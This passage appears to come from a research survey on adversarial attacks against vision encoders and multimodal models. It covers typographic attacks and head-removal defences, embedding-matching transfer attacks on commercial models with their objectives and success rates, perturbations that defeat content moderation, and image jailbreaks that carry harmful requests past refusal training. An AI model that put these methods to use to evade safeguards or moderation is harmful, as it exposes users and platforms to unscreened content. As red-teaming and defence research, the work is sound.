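A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this view. They took two unrelated pictures and changed the pixels of the first until its activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer matched those of the second. With an ordinary classifier, the result still looked more like the first picture. A late layer's activations can therefore indicate one object while a person sees another. This is a problem for anyone who names SAE features by looking at natural photographs, because the photographs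 show what usually activates a feature but little of what else could. These experiments used image classifiers rather than CLIP, but contrastive training also rewards any pattern that helps match an image with its caption, so the argument probably applies to CLIP too.

### Words that override the picture

People can see the pattern in the pixels of a typographic attack. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that responded to the same concept in different forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, writing the name may be enough to activate it. The researchers tested this by attaching handwritten labels to objects. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, recounts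 that CLIP then classified each object as whatever was written on its label.

CLIP naturally learns to read during training because captions often repeat words that appear in the image. An attacker can exploit this with a pen or image-editing software, without gradients, a surrogate model or access to the target model. This is a misperception attack as defined in the previous section. A later section covers a different use of text, pictures that contain a harmful request in writing.

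In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of real objects with misleading words. *Not What You Asked For* reports that these words reduced accuracy by 26% on average across 99 vision-language models. The attacks still worked on large multimodal models, especially those built on a vulnerable encoder, but Westerhoff and colleagues found that those with larger language models were harder to fool.

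It is less clear how much of a word's meaning the encoder represents, as opposed to the look of its letters. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) studied this with pairs of words that look different but mean the same, and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. They found that letter form and meaning compete in the early layers.

### Where CLIP reads

Hufe and colleagues studied how five CLIP encoders of different sizes process written words. They overlaid a wrong class name on photographs from 100 classes and trained two probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. The object probe improved gradually across layers. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the network, then improved abruptly and reached more than 99% accuracy in the last layer of every encoder. Its accuracy tended to rise after attention steps and fall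 after MLPs, which suggested that attention heads add information about the word to the class token.

To find these heads, the researchers placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that contained little writing. They scored each head by what share of its attention to patches fell on the text. A few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe's performance began to rise sharply only after the layers that contained these heads.

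The defence removes these heads' contributions to the class token. It tests the heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and removes a head if doing so improves accuracy on attacked photographs. It stops when accuracy on ordinary photographs has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. It removed 8 of 144 heads in the smallest encoder and 26 of 576 in the largest.

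A further experiment tested whether the heads cause the error. Each head divides its attention between the patches and the class token. Hufe and colleagues fixed the class token's share at different values between 0 and 1. Raising the share reduced the information the head took from the patches and weakened the attack, while lowering it strengthened the attack. This smooth change in both directions is better evidence that the heads cause the error than a single ablation would be. In one example, CLIP gave a firearm labelled "banana" a 3.2% probability of being a firearm, and the defence raised this to 75.4%.

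Across the five encoders, the defence raised accuracy on photographs with overlaid words by 17 to 22 percentage points. On three sets of typographic attack images with handwritten notes, the gains ranged from 9 to 31 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs from the same 100 classes fell by less than one point, and the largest loss on any ordinary test was 1.7 points, for one encoder's recognition of aircraft types. The researchers also applied the method to a CLIP model adapted to skin lesions. On one test set for melanoma, misleading text cut the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the defence raised it to 81.4%.

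The defended encoders lost much of their ability to read. On a test in which CLIP must match a photographed word to a list of candidates, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. The smallest encoder dropped from about 55% to 25% with the shorter list. Hufe and colleagues call these models "dyslexic" and recommend them only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

They also tried a much simpler defence that uses no knowledge of CLIP's internals. An ordinary text detector finds any text in the image, which is then blurred before CLIP receives it. On photographs with overlaid words, blurring did better than removing heads in all five encoders, by between 2 and 11 points, with almost no loss on ordinary photographs. However, blurring requires an extra step for every image, while removing the heads requires no further work once it is done.

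Neither defence was tested against an adaptive attacker. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible because an attacker can't compute gradients through the choice of a word. But an attacker could work without gradients, by trying many words, fonts and positions on the defended model and keeping whatever works best.

### Comparing ways to suppress text

Joseph and colleagues removed SAE features instead of heads. They selected features that were more active on photographs with overlaid words than on the originals, and added others with similar directions. They set the resulting 495 features, about 1% of the total, to zero in CLIP's last layer. They compared the result with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that trains a token and places it before each class name in the input to CLIP's text encoder. The table shows the share of attacked images that CLIP classified correctly.

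| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE suppression | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

SAE suppression reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 points. On its own, it beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, and by only about one image out of 110, although the paper presents its results as the state of the art. Combining the two methods clearly helped on one of the three sets. SAE suppression has a practical advantage because it changes the image encoder. Defense-Prefix changes only how CLIP encodes class names, so it cannot help a LLaVA-type model, which does not use CLIP's text encoder.

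Later work found the responsible heads much faster. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, used random directions in place of trained features. For a head and a random direction u, let Vⱼ = vⱼ · u be the amount of that direction in patch j, and let F = Σⱼ aⱼ Vⱼ be the amount in the head's output. The effect on F of a small increase in the raw attention score for patch j is

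aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

This value is positive if the patch contains more of the direction than the head's weighted average. The method compares the positive values on patches that contain text with those on other patches, averages the comparison over many random directions, and selects the heads that stand out within their layer. It needs only 1,280 images with added text and took under a minute per encoder on one graphics processor. In the published runs, Dyslexify took between one and seven hours on its full training data for the three encoders that Hufe and colleagues timed.

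The next table gives average accuracy for five CLIP encoders, in per cent. The last column is for ordinary photographs.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Added text | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Random directions | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

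The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Liu, Ye and colleagues gave Dyslexify the same small sample of images as their own method. With the full data, Dyslexify averaged 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the first three sets, still worse than the new method but by a smaller margin.

In November 2026 the group returned to SAEs in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They trained an SAE variant with a separate set of features for each head and added a switch that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on photographs without text. With one way of selecting heads, the switch reduced the average accuracy loss on ordinary photographs from 1.0 to 0.2 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 0.5 to 5.6 points.

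The SAE contributed little to the defence. Accuracy under attack was about the same as with random directions, and a ranking that used no SAE predicted the effect of removing each head nearly as well as the best SAE-based one. The SAE's main advantage was that it could identify suitable heads from unlabelled photographs with no added text.

The November paper also has the most thorough control for chance. For each encoder, the researchers removed 20 random sets of heads, each the same size as the selected set and from the same late layers. The average change in accuracy under attack ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points across encoders, whereas removing the selected heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points. A single random draw is a weak control because results varied widely between random sets, and in the largest encoder the best one came within 0.2 points of the selected heads.

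The selected heads respond to writing in general. When the researchers replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads stayed almost the same in the smallest encoder and broadly similar in a larger one. In the smallest encoder, even blank borders produced a useful ranking, so some of its "text" heads may respond to the edges of the picture.

### Multimodal models that need to read

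These results are for CLIP as a classifier, where the classification depends entirely on the class token. A LLaVA-type model receives the patch vectors, which Dyslexify deliberately leaves unchanged. Hufe and colleagues note that text can still reach the language model through these vectors.

In complete multimodal models, Liu, Ye and colleagues set the selected heads' entire output to zero, including what those heads add to the patches, then asked the models to identify objects in photographs containing misleading words. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points for models from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families and by at most 0.2 points for InternVL3.5. These gains are much smaller than the 17 to 27 points that the same method gained on CLIP, though Liu, Ye and colleagues call them substantial.

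The claims in the November paper are more cautious. On a Gemma 3 model, removing random heads worked about as well as removing the selected ones, except on the hardest questions, where removing the selected heads led to 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. On InternVL3.5, removing the selected heads changed almost nothing. The researchers do not claim that their choice of heads is better than chance for multimodal models in general, and they did not measure the effect on reading.

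That effect matters because people use multimodal models to read forms, signs and screens. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that asks two kinds of question about the same photographs, one about an object and the other about text that belongs to the scene. Each photograph also comes in versions with a misleading word added where it doesn't cover the original text.

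The researchers fine-tuned six models separately on two sets of 16,000 examples each. One set contained only object questions with misleading words, which teaches a model to ignore text. The other mixed these with questions about the scene's own text. The table gives two of the models' accuracy, in per cent, on multiple-choice questions about objects and open questions about text.

| Model | Training | Object | Object, attacked | Text | Text, attacked |
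|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None added | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| | Ignore text | 97.6 | 98.1 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| | Read or ignore | 97.4 | 97.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None added | 96.1 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| | Ignore text | 97.9 | 98.7 | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| | Read or ignore | 98.1 | 98.7 | 84.1 | 85.1 |

Models that learned to ignore text became very hard to fool about objects, but they scored 4 to 39 points lower on questions about text when there was no attack. The mixed training avoided most of this loss, and several models read text better than before.

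These figures probably overstate the protection. After training, both models in the table did better on attacked object questions than on ordinary ones, which is odd if the misleading word is only a distraction. The word was always one of the wrong options, so a model could learn to rule out any option it found written in the picture. All the added words also had the same typeface and one of eight colours, and the models may have learned to recognise that style, as the probe by Hufe and colleagues learned to detect a trace of the overlay. An attack that used a different style, or put a wrong answer on a real sign, would be a harder test.

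Waseda and colleagues also tested which part of the model has to change. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training only the vision encoder lowered accuracy on attacked object questions from 65.9% to 62.3%, while training only the language model raised it to 98.5%. On LLaVA, training only the encoder gave some protection but reduced reading accuracy from 49.5% to 41.7%. One reason to expect this is that only the language model has access to both the image and the user's question. The encoder processes the image without the question, so it cannot tell whether a word is the answer or a distraction.

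*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a different design, in which the encoder receives a written instruction together with the image. An instruction to represent the text makes the encoder better at recognising overlaid words, and an instruction to ignore the text makes it harder to mislead. The same encoder can serve both purposes if another part of the system chooses the right instruction.

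### Pixel perturbations

Hufe et al. and Liu, Ye et al. tested their defences only on written words, and there is little reason to expect them to stop pixel perturbations. Dyslexify removes at most about a tenth of an encoder's heads, and a perturbation can act through all the others. In a LLaVA-type model, the perturbation can also act through the patch vectors, which Dyslexify barely affects. An attacker with white-box access would compute the gradient through the repaired encoder, so the resulting perturbation would not rely on the removed heads.

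The repair might still block one kind of attack. Hufe and colleagues warn that an attacker could design images to increase the text heads' attention to patches, which would strengthen a typographic attack. Removing the heads prevents this. A direct test would compute perturbations separately for the original and the repaired encoder and compare how large a budget each attack needs.

Written words suited this kind of analysis because researchers could produce any number of labelled examples by adding text to photographs, they knew which patches contained the text, and a small group of heads carried it to the class token. No one can mark the patches that contain a perturbation's harmful pattern, because it usually covers the whole image. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the perturbation also relies on patterns that the model uses to recognise ordinary photographs. There may then be no small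 set of parts to remove, and a defender would have to retrain the encoder to depend on different features.

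## Matching embeddings: attacks on the encoder alone

An attacker can exploit the patterns an encoder relies on without running the language model. The language model receives a picture only as the encoder's vectors, so if a photograph of a dog produces the vectors of a panda, the model should describe a panda. Many of the attacks that now work on commercial models use this method. To carry out this kind of misperception attack, the attacker needs one or more public encoders and a picture of what they want the model to report.

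### The objective

Let f be the encoder, x the image the attacker starts from and x_t the target picture. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

cos( f(x + δ), f(x_t) ), within the budget ε

The usual method is again projected gradient descent, but here the gradient only has to pass through the encoder. This saves computation because the encoder is usually much smaller than the language model. The attacker also doesn't have to guess the user's question or choose the exact words the model should output.

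Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the encoder gives the dog photograph the embedding (1, 0) and the panda photograph (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. The attacker finds a perturbation that changes the dog's embedding to (0.6, 0.8), though a person still sees a dog. The new embedding is more similar to the panda's (0.8) than to the original dog's (0.6).

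The target can also be a caption, since CLIP places texts and images in the same space, but captions make poor targets on their own. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that AttackVLM, the 2023 attack that began this line of work, was more successful at matching images to other images than to texts. A likely reason is that contrastive training only requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to other captions. Images and texts can therefore stay in separate regions of the space, and pushing an image's embedding all the way to a text's may put it where no real picture would be.

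### Targeted and untargeted versions

The attack above is targeted. An untargeted attack has no x_t and minimises cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ), the similarity to the original image. In the example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) are equally good for an untargeted attacker because both have a similarity of 0.6 to the dog, but only the first helps an attacker who wants the model to report a panda.

*VEAttack* (2025) is an untargeted attack that lowers the similarity between the original and perturbed patch vectors instead of using the class token. This makes sense against a LLaVA-type model, which receives only the patch vectors.

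Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, tested a different untargeted attack on several OpenAI models. For each captioned photograph, they replaced a word in the caption and then changed the picture by at most 2/255 to make it less similar to the altered caption. They computed these changes on ALBEF, an older open model that matches pictures with texts, and asked the OpenAI models whether each picture and caption matched. The attack succeeded in about 73% of cases on GPT-4.1 nano, 72% on GPT-4.1 mini, 35% on GPT-5 nano and 50% on GPT-5 mini. On a smaller sample, it succeeded in 56% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 45% on GPT-5.5.

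Ren and colleagues conclude that the GPT-5 models are more robust than the GPT-4.1 models. That may be true, but these figures are weak evidence about attacks through images, because the changed word could account for much of the success. In their tests of transfer from ALBEF to CLIP, a standard image attack made CLIP miss the right caption in 8% of cases, while a standard text attack did so in 29%. The full method succeeded in 48% of cases even when the pictures could change by only 1/255. A model that noticed the wrong word and correctly answered that the caption did not fit would presumably count as fooled, so the differences among the OpenAI models might reflect how strictly each one judges a caption. A test with altered pictures and untouched captions would settle this.

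### Carrying a harmful concept past refusal

Most attacks on embeddings aim to make the model misdescribe an image. In *Jailbreak in Pieces* (2023), Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh used one to get past refusal training instead. They computed a harmless-looking image whose CLIP embedding matched that of a picture of something dangerous or illegal, then sent it to the model with a generic question about whatever the image showed. The question contained nothing a model would normally refuse, since the harmful part of the request came through the encoder.

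The attack worked on LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 without access to their language models. It worked when the target was a picture, including a picture of harmful words, but mostly failed when the target was the embedding of a harmful text. This supports the idea that refusal training on text does not fully carry over to images, since the models accepted a concept as image vectors that they would have refused in writing.

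An undisguised picture of the same thing would give the language model similar vectors, so the perturbation may contribute little to the jailbreak itself. It mainly hides the content from people and from filters that inspect the pixels. The researchers computed their images using the same kind of encoder that the attacked models contain. The next section discusses whether jailbreak images work on models with unknown encoders.

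### Combining encoders and cropping images

An adversarial image computed on one public encoder rarely fools a commercial model. When Zhao and colleagues ran AttackVLM against GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, using one CLIP encoder at a time, it succeeded in 0 to 3% of cases. The perturbation probably depends too heavily on quirks of the encoder used to compute it.

One remedy is to use several encoders f₁ … f_M at once and maximise the sum of the similarities:

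Σₘ cos( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_t) )

A change that exploits a quirk of one encoder now adds little to the total, so the optimisation favours changes that work on all of them. The attack's success depends heavily on which encoders are used. Zhao and colleagues found that transfer was hardest between encoders that divide the image into patches of different sizes. In one comparison, images computed on two CLIP encoders with patches of 32 by 32 pixels succeeded 70% of the time on Claude 3.7 and 79% on GPT-4o. Images computed on two with patches of 14 by 14 succeeded 6% of the time on Claude 3.7 and 94% on GPT-4o. The final version of their attack, M-Attack-V2, combines four CLIP encoders with three patch sizes.

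M-Attack, its predecessor from 2025, also introduced random crops. At each step, it cuts a random region from the attacker's image and another from the target image, and moves the first region's embedding towards the second's. The perturbation then has to work in many positions and at many scales, which helps because the attacker does not know how a commercial model resizes or divides an image. According to Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases on models such as GPT-4o.

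However, random cropping makes M-Attack's steps partly cancel one another, because even heavily overlapping crops can have almost unrelated gradients. With the target fixed, the cosine similarity between two crops' gradients fell below 0.1 once the crops overlapped by less than about 80%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's fixed grid. If a crop shifts by a few pixels, every patch contains a slightly different piece of the image, and the gradient for each pixel changes sharply.

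M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of K crops before each step. If one crop's gradient has variance σ² and the errors of different crops have an average correlation of ρ̄, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ̄ · σ²

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, for example, this comes to 0.19σ², less than a fifth of the variance for a single crop. More crops reduce the first term further, but the second approaches ρ̄σ² as their number grows.

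Cropping the attacker's image varies the view from which the perturbation is computed, but cropping the target changes the goal, since a random piece of a panda photograph may contain only bamboo. M-Attack-V2 therefore keeps the target nearly whole and adds a few pictures with similar content, so that the goal varies without moving to a different subject.

In a test on GPT-6 Astra, using one crop at a time instead of an average reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 57%. Also removing the additional target pictures reduced it to 49%. On GPT-6 Luna, a third OpenAI model, the same changes reduced the success rate from 58% to 44% and then to 32%.

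### Matching parts of the picture

An image embedding compresses the whole picture into one vector and may lose details that another model would detect. FOA-Attack, also from 2025, therefore matches patch vectors as well. It groups similar patch vectors, represents each group by its average, and pairs the groups of one image with those of the other so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. It doesn't match patches by position because the dog and the panda may be in different parts of their pictures.

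This is an optimal transport problem. Suppose each image has K groups, with averages a₁ … a_K for the attacker's image and b₁ … b_K for the target. The method chooses weights Pᵢⱼ that minimise

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ))

where the weights are not negative and each group in either image has a total weight of 1/K. Take two groups per image, an animal and a background. If pairing animal with animal costs 0.2 and background with background costs 0.3, the total is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. If the crossed pairs cost 0.7 and 0.6, that arrangement totals 0.65, so the method chooses the first. The attacker then changes the pixels to make the chosen pairs more alike.

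Requiring every group to be fully matched can force bad pairings, for example when the attacker's image contains a fence and the target contains nothing similar. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) describes an extension of FOA-Attack called IAU-FOA, which relaxes this requirement for groups that have no good counterpart. IAU-FOA also computes the perturbation on brighter, darker and differently tinted copies of the image.

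Experiments that removed or changed parts of IAU-FOA help show which of these ideas matter. Averaged over six commercial models, the full attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases on a test set of 100 image pairs. The rate was 69.2% without any matching of patch groups, 81.2% with strict matching instead of the relaxed version, and 67.5% without the brighter, darker and tinted copies. The simple colour changes therefore contributed about as much as matching patch groups with optimal transport.

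### Using more of the encoder

The attacks so far use only the encoder's final output. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, argue that the last layer is too specific to each encoder and that the layers before it have more in common with other models. They measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same set of pictures. For matrices X and Y with one row per picture, and with the average of each column subtracted,

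CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high value means that pictures that are close together in one network tend to be close together in the other, even if their vectors have different lengths. On 1,000 pictures, some of the late layers of a large CLIP encoder were more similar to late layers of the encoder in InternVL-3.5 than the two final layers were to each other.

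Their attack, O-Attack, matches the target at several late layers. It switches off random parts of the encoders while computing the perturbation, so that it cannot depend on any particular part, and favours perturbations that work about equally well on all the surrogates. It also uses captions, moving the image towards the target's caption and away from its own. Without the captions, the average success rate on six models fell from 81.4% to 64.2%. Captions seem to be useful as additional guidance, even though they work poorly as the only target.

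*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents VISTA, a method that covers parts of the attacker's image, asks a multimodal model to describe what remains, and measures how much the description changes. It then concentrates the perturbation on the regions that changed the description most. One version queries an open model, Qwen3-VL, and doesn't use the target commercial model until the final test. The other queries the commercial model itself 121 times per image, which improved the success rate by only four to six percentage points.

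### Results on commercial models

The table gives success rates in per cent and shows how much these attacks have improved. Zhao and colleagues ran all of them on the same 100 image pairs with a budget of 16/255. The AttackVLM row gives its best result among three surrogates.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| M-Attack | 40 | 40 | 85 |
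| FOA-Attack | 44 | 45 | 87 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60 | 61 | 97 |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates | 73 | 75 | 99 |

The two additional surrogates are DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, and a small multimodal model from the InternVL family.

These rates are imprecise, because with 100 pairs, chance alone can move a rate of 60% by about ten points either way. In other experiments that Zhao and colleagues ran at nominally the same settings, M-Attack-V2 scored 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra and between 58% and 76% on GPT-6 Luna. In a test with 1,000 pairs, it scored 53% on GPT-6 Astra and 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol, while M-Attack scored 28% and 26%. The newer attack is clearly better, but its success rate on these two models is better described as about half than as 60%.

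Attack success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 44% to 51% of cases on the three GPT-6 models at 8/255, but in at most 20% at 4/255. People can sometimes notice the larger perturbations. Participants looking specifically for altered images identified 42% of those made at 16/255 and 27% of those made at 8/255.

The newer attacks have higher reported averages, mostly on slightly older models. IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% success on six commercial models, tested with 1,000 pairs. On the five more recent models mentioned earlier, it averaged 66.7%, compared with 41.7% for M-Attack-V2. Its rates on those five ranged from 56% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. O-Attack used only three CLIP encoders as surrogates and averaged 77.1% on ten models, including 77% on GPT-5.4, 82% on Claude 4.6 and 81% on Gemini 3.1. Nie and colleagues describe all ten as commercial,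 although several have public weights. Neither group compared IAU-FOA with O-Attack.

The version of VISTA that does not contact the commercial model succeeded in 93% of cases on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. M-Attack did as well or slightly better on the first two models, with 96% and 81%. VISTA had an advantage only on Claude, where M-Attack scored 9% and FOA-Attack 20%. Those baselines are surprisingly low. In the tests of IAU-FOA, M-Attack scored 42.5% on the same Claude model under a stricter threshold for success. M-Attack had more surrogates in those tests, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because Nie and colleagues measured 42.8% on Claude 4.6 with only three. VISTA's advantage over M-Attack on Claude may therefore be much smaller than Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report.

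Giving the model more time to reason does not reliably prevent these attacks. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded in 64% of cases without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 98% of cases on OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. In one example, o3 identified the central area as suspicious and zoomed in on it, but still gave an answer close to the target. This is not very surprising, because the closer view contains the same perturbation and passes through an encoder again.

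Processing the image before the model receives it helps more, though ordinary compression is not enough. Averaged over six commercial models, JPEG compression reduced IAU-FOA's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%. Zhao and colleagues tested a stronger method, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. At the stronger of two settings, M-Attack-V2 succeeded in only 6% to 8% of cases on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, but at that setting the diffusion model comes close to generating a new picture. In these tests the attackers did not adapt their images to the defence.

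### What the success rates measure

The tests behind these figures follow a similar procedure. The attacked model describes the perturbed image and, separately, the target picture. A second model, the judge, then scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues use a threshold of 0.3 for success, as do Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, while the tests of IAU-FOA and O-Attack use 0.5. Success rates based on different thresholds are therefore not directly comparable.

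The attacks often convey the general subject of the target without its details, which can be enough for a description to pass the lower threshold. Zhao and colleagues also checked descriptions against keywords that people had chosen for each target picture. On GPT-6 Astra, where M-Attack-V2 had a success rate of 60%, half of the descriptions matched at least half the keywords and only 20% matched all of them. VISTA succeeded in 93% of cases on GPT-5, but only 35% of the descriptions contained at least two of the three keywords.

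The judge seems reasonably reliable. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared its verdicts with human verdicts on 300 samples and found 93.7% agreement. Accidental matches are probably rare, since AttackVLM, which hardly works on these models, scored between 0 and 3%.

These figures measure how often an attack makes the model describe a picture wrongly in the way the attacker intended. They are not jailbreak rates, because the user asks for a description of the picture, which the model has no reason to refuse. The 97% rate on Claude Sonnet 5.5 therefore doesn't show how often that model would comply with a harmful request.

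The effect extends beyond descriptions. Nie and colleagues asked six models questions about the original pictures, and O-Attack reduced their average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. Such a consistent effect on varied questions is good evidence that the attack changes what the models perceive.

They also tested moderation by perturbing unsafe pictures and asking commercial models whether each one belonged to a given category of banned content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the original pictures on average but only 9.1% of the perturbed ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate dropped from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models often justified the wrong verdict by describing a harmless scene. In one example, a model described violent content as people walking near a wall. Wang, Pang and colleagues had found almost no effect when they tried to raise GPT-5's quality scores for images, so moderation appears to be much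 easier to attack than scoring, at least with these methods. A platform that relies on a multimodal model to screen uploads is exposed to this attack even if the model never complies with a harmful request.

### Are shared encoders the common weakness?

An image that fools a public encoder should also fool every model that contains it. Some evidence supports this. O-Attack's three surrogates were all CLIP encoders, and its highest success rate among 24 models was 95.5%, on LLaVA 1.6, which also uses a CLIP encoder. Zhao and colleagues found that surrogates with a suitable patch size worked far better on a given commercial model, as expected if resemblance to the hidden encoder matters.

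But an identical encoder cannot be the whole explanation. AttackVLM succeeded in 0 to 3% of cases on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It should have succeeded far more often if either model contained, unmodified, one of the public CLIP encoders on which Zhao and colleagues ran it. O-Attack also succeeded in 90.4% of cases on InternVL-3.5, whose developers have their own family of encoders. Developers of most commercial models do not disclose which encoder they use, so outsiders cannot check how closely it resembles a public one.

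Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raise the further objection that ten encoders attended to noticeably different regions of the same picture. One picture is a small sample, and two encoders can attend to different places and still produce similar vectors, so this is only weak evidence that their vulnerabilities differ. The uneven results across commercial models are stronger evidence. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 99% of cases on GPT-4o but only about half to two-thirds on GPT-6 Astra, while its success on Anthropic's models rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The older and newer tests used different judges, but this probably doesn't explain the opposite trends. Something in how each developer builds or trains its models must affect how well the attack transfers.

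Separately trained encoders may also share the useful but invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, because developers of multimodal models train on large and probably overlapping internet datasets. This would explain why combining surrogates works so well, since it selects patterns that several encoders have learned independently. It would also explain why a combination that included DINOv2, which was trained without captions, improved the attack on GPT-6 models.

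Some of the patterns may contain a faint but visible drawing of the target picture. Zhao and colleagues found that successful perturbations tended to contain clearer shapes from the target, and Nie and colleagues saw coherent outlines of the target's objects when they amplified their perturbations. Any encoder sensitive enough to low contrast might respond to such a drawing, whatever its weights. That would make these attacks easier to explain but harder to prevent, because training a new encoder from scratch would not be enough to stop them.

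To separate these explanations, researchers would have to build several multimodal models that differ only in their encoders and compare how well the same attack images work on each. Some encoders would have copied weights, and others would be trained independently on the same or different data. For now, the evidence suggests that attacks transfer mainly because encoders learn similar features, rather than because they have identical weights, although using a public encoder does make a model easier to attack.

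## Whether jailbreak images carry over to other models

Attackers who have a model's weights can compute one image that makes it comply with many harmful requests. Images designed to make one model misdescribe them often work on commercial models too. If jailbreak images transferred as well, anyone with an open model could use it to bypass a commercial model's safety training. A large study in 2024 found almost no transfer of jailbreak images. Several papers published since then report attacks that transfer much better, though most of these attacks also give the attacker some further advantage.

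### A test on more than 40 models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open models. They mainly used Prismatic, a collection of models that share a basic design but differ in their encoders, language models and training data, so they could check whether having a particular component in common helps an image transfer between models.

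The researchers wanted universal images, so they maximised the probability of complete harmful answers across a set of requests. They used three sets: AdvBench, one drawn from Anthropic's human preference data, and a new one covering 51 harmful topics. The commercial model Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful the answers were and how useful they would be to the person asking.

The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the attacked model in fewer than 500 optimisation steps, even when its language model had gone through safety training. None of the images transferred to any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Changing the set of requests or the starting image made no difference. A shared encoder helps attacks on embeddings transfer, but it apparently does not help jailbreak images computed through the whole model.

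Combining surrogates helps misperception attacks a great deal, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried it with jailbreak images. They computed one image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, including on requests not used to compute it, and took about as many steps to compute as an image for a single model. But it failed on every model outside the group. If eight models are no harder to jailbreak together than one, a great many images must work on all eight, and nothing in the optimisation favours one that also works on a ninth.

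### Transfer between near-copies

The researchers then looked for cases where transfer would be easier. They took four models that started from the same CLIP encoder, the same Vicuna language model and the same random projector weights. One was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the others were trained on that data plus one or two more datasets. An image computed on the first model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The first model's score with that image was about 87.5%.

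Further training makes an image less effective in much the same way. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data worked less and less well on later versions of that model. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

A small difference in training was enough to prevent transfer. LLaVA-1.5's developers first trained the projector alone, but some developers skip this stage. A jailbreak image computed on a model trained without this stage had no effect on a model trained with it, although both had started from identical weights.

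The researchers now had nine near-copies, so they computed an image on eight and tested it on the ninth. This worked almost as well as attacking the ninth model directly, and better than using one or two near-copies. The exception was again the two-stage model, on which the attack failed even with eight near-copies. Few attackers will have eight near-copies of a commercial model. The result matters more to a company that lightly fine-tunes a public model when many other fine-tuned versions are available to download.

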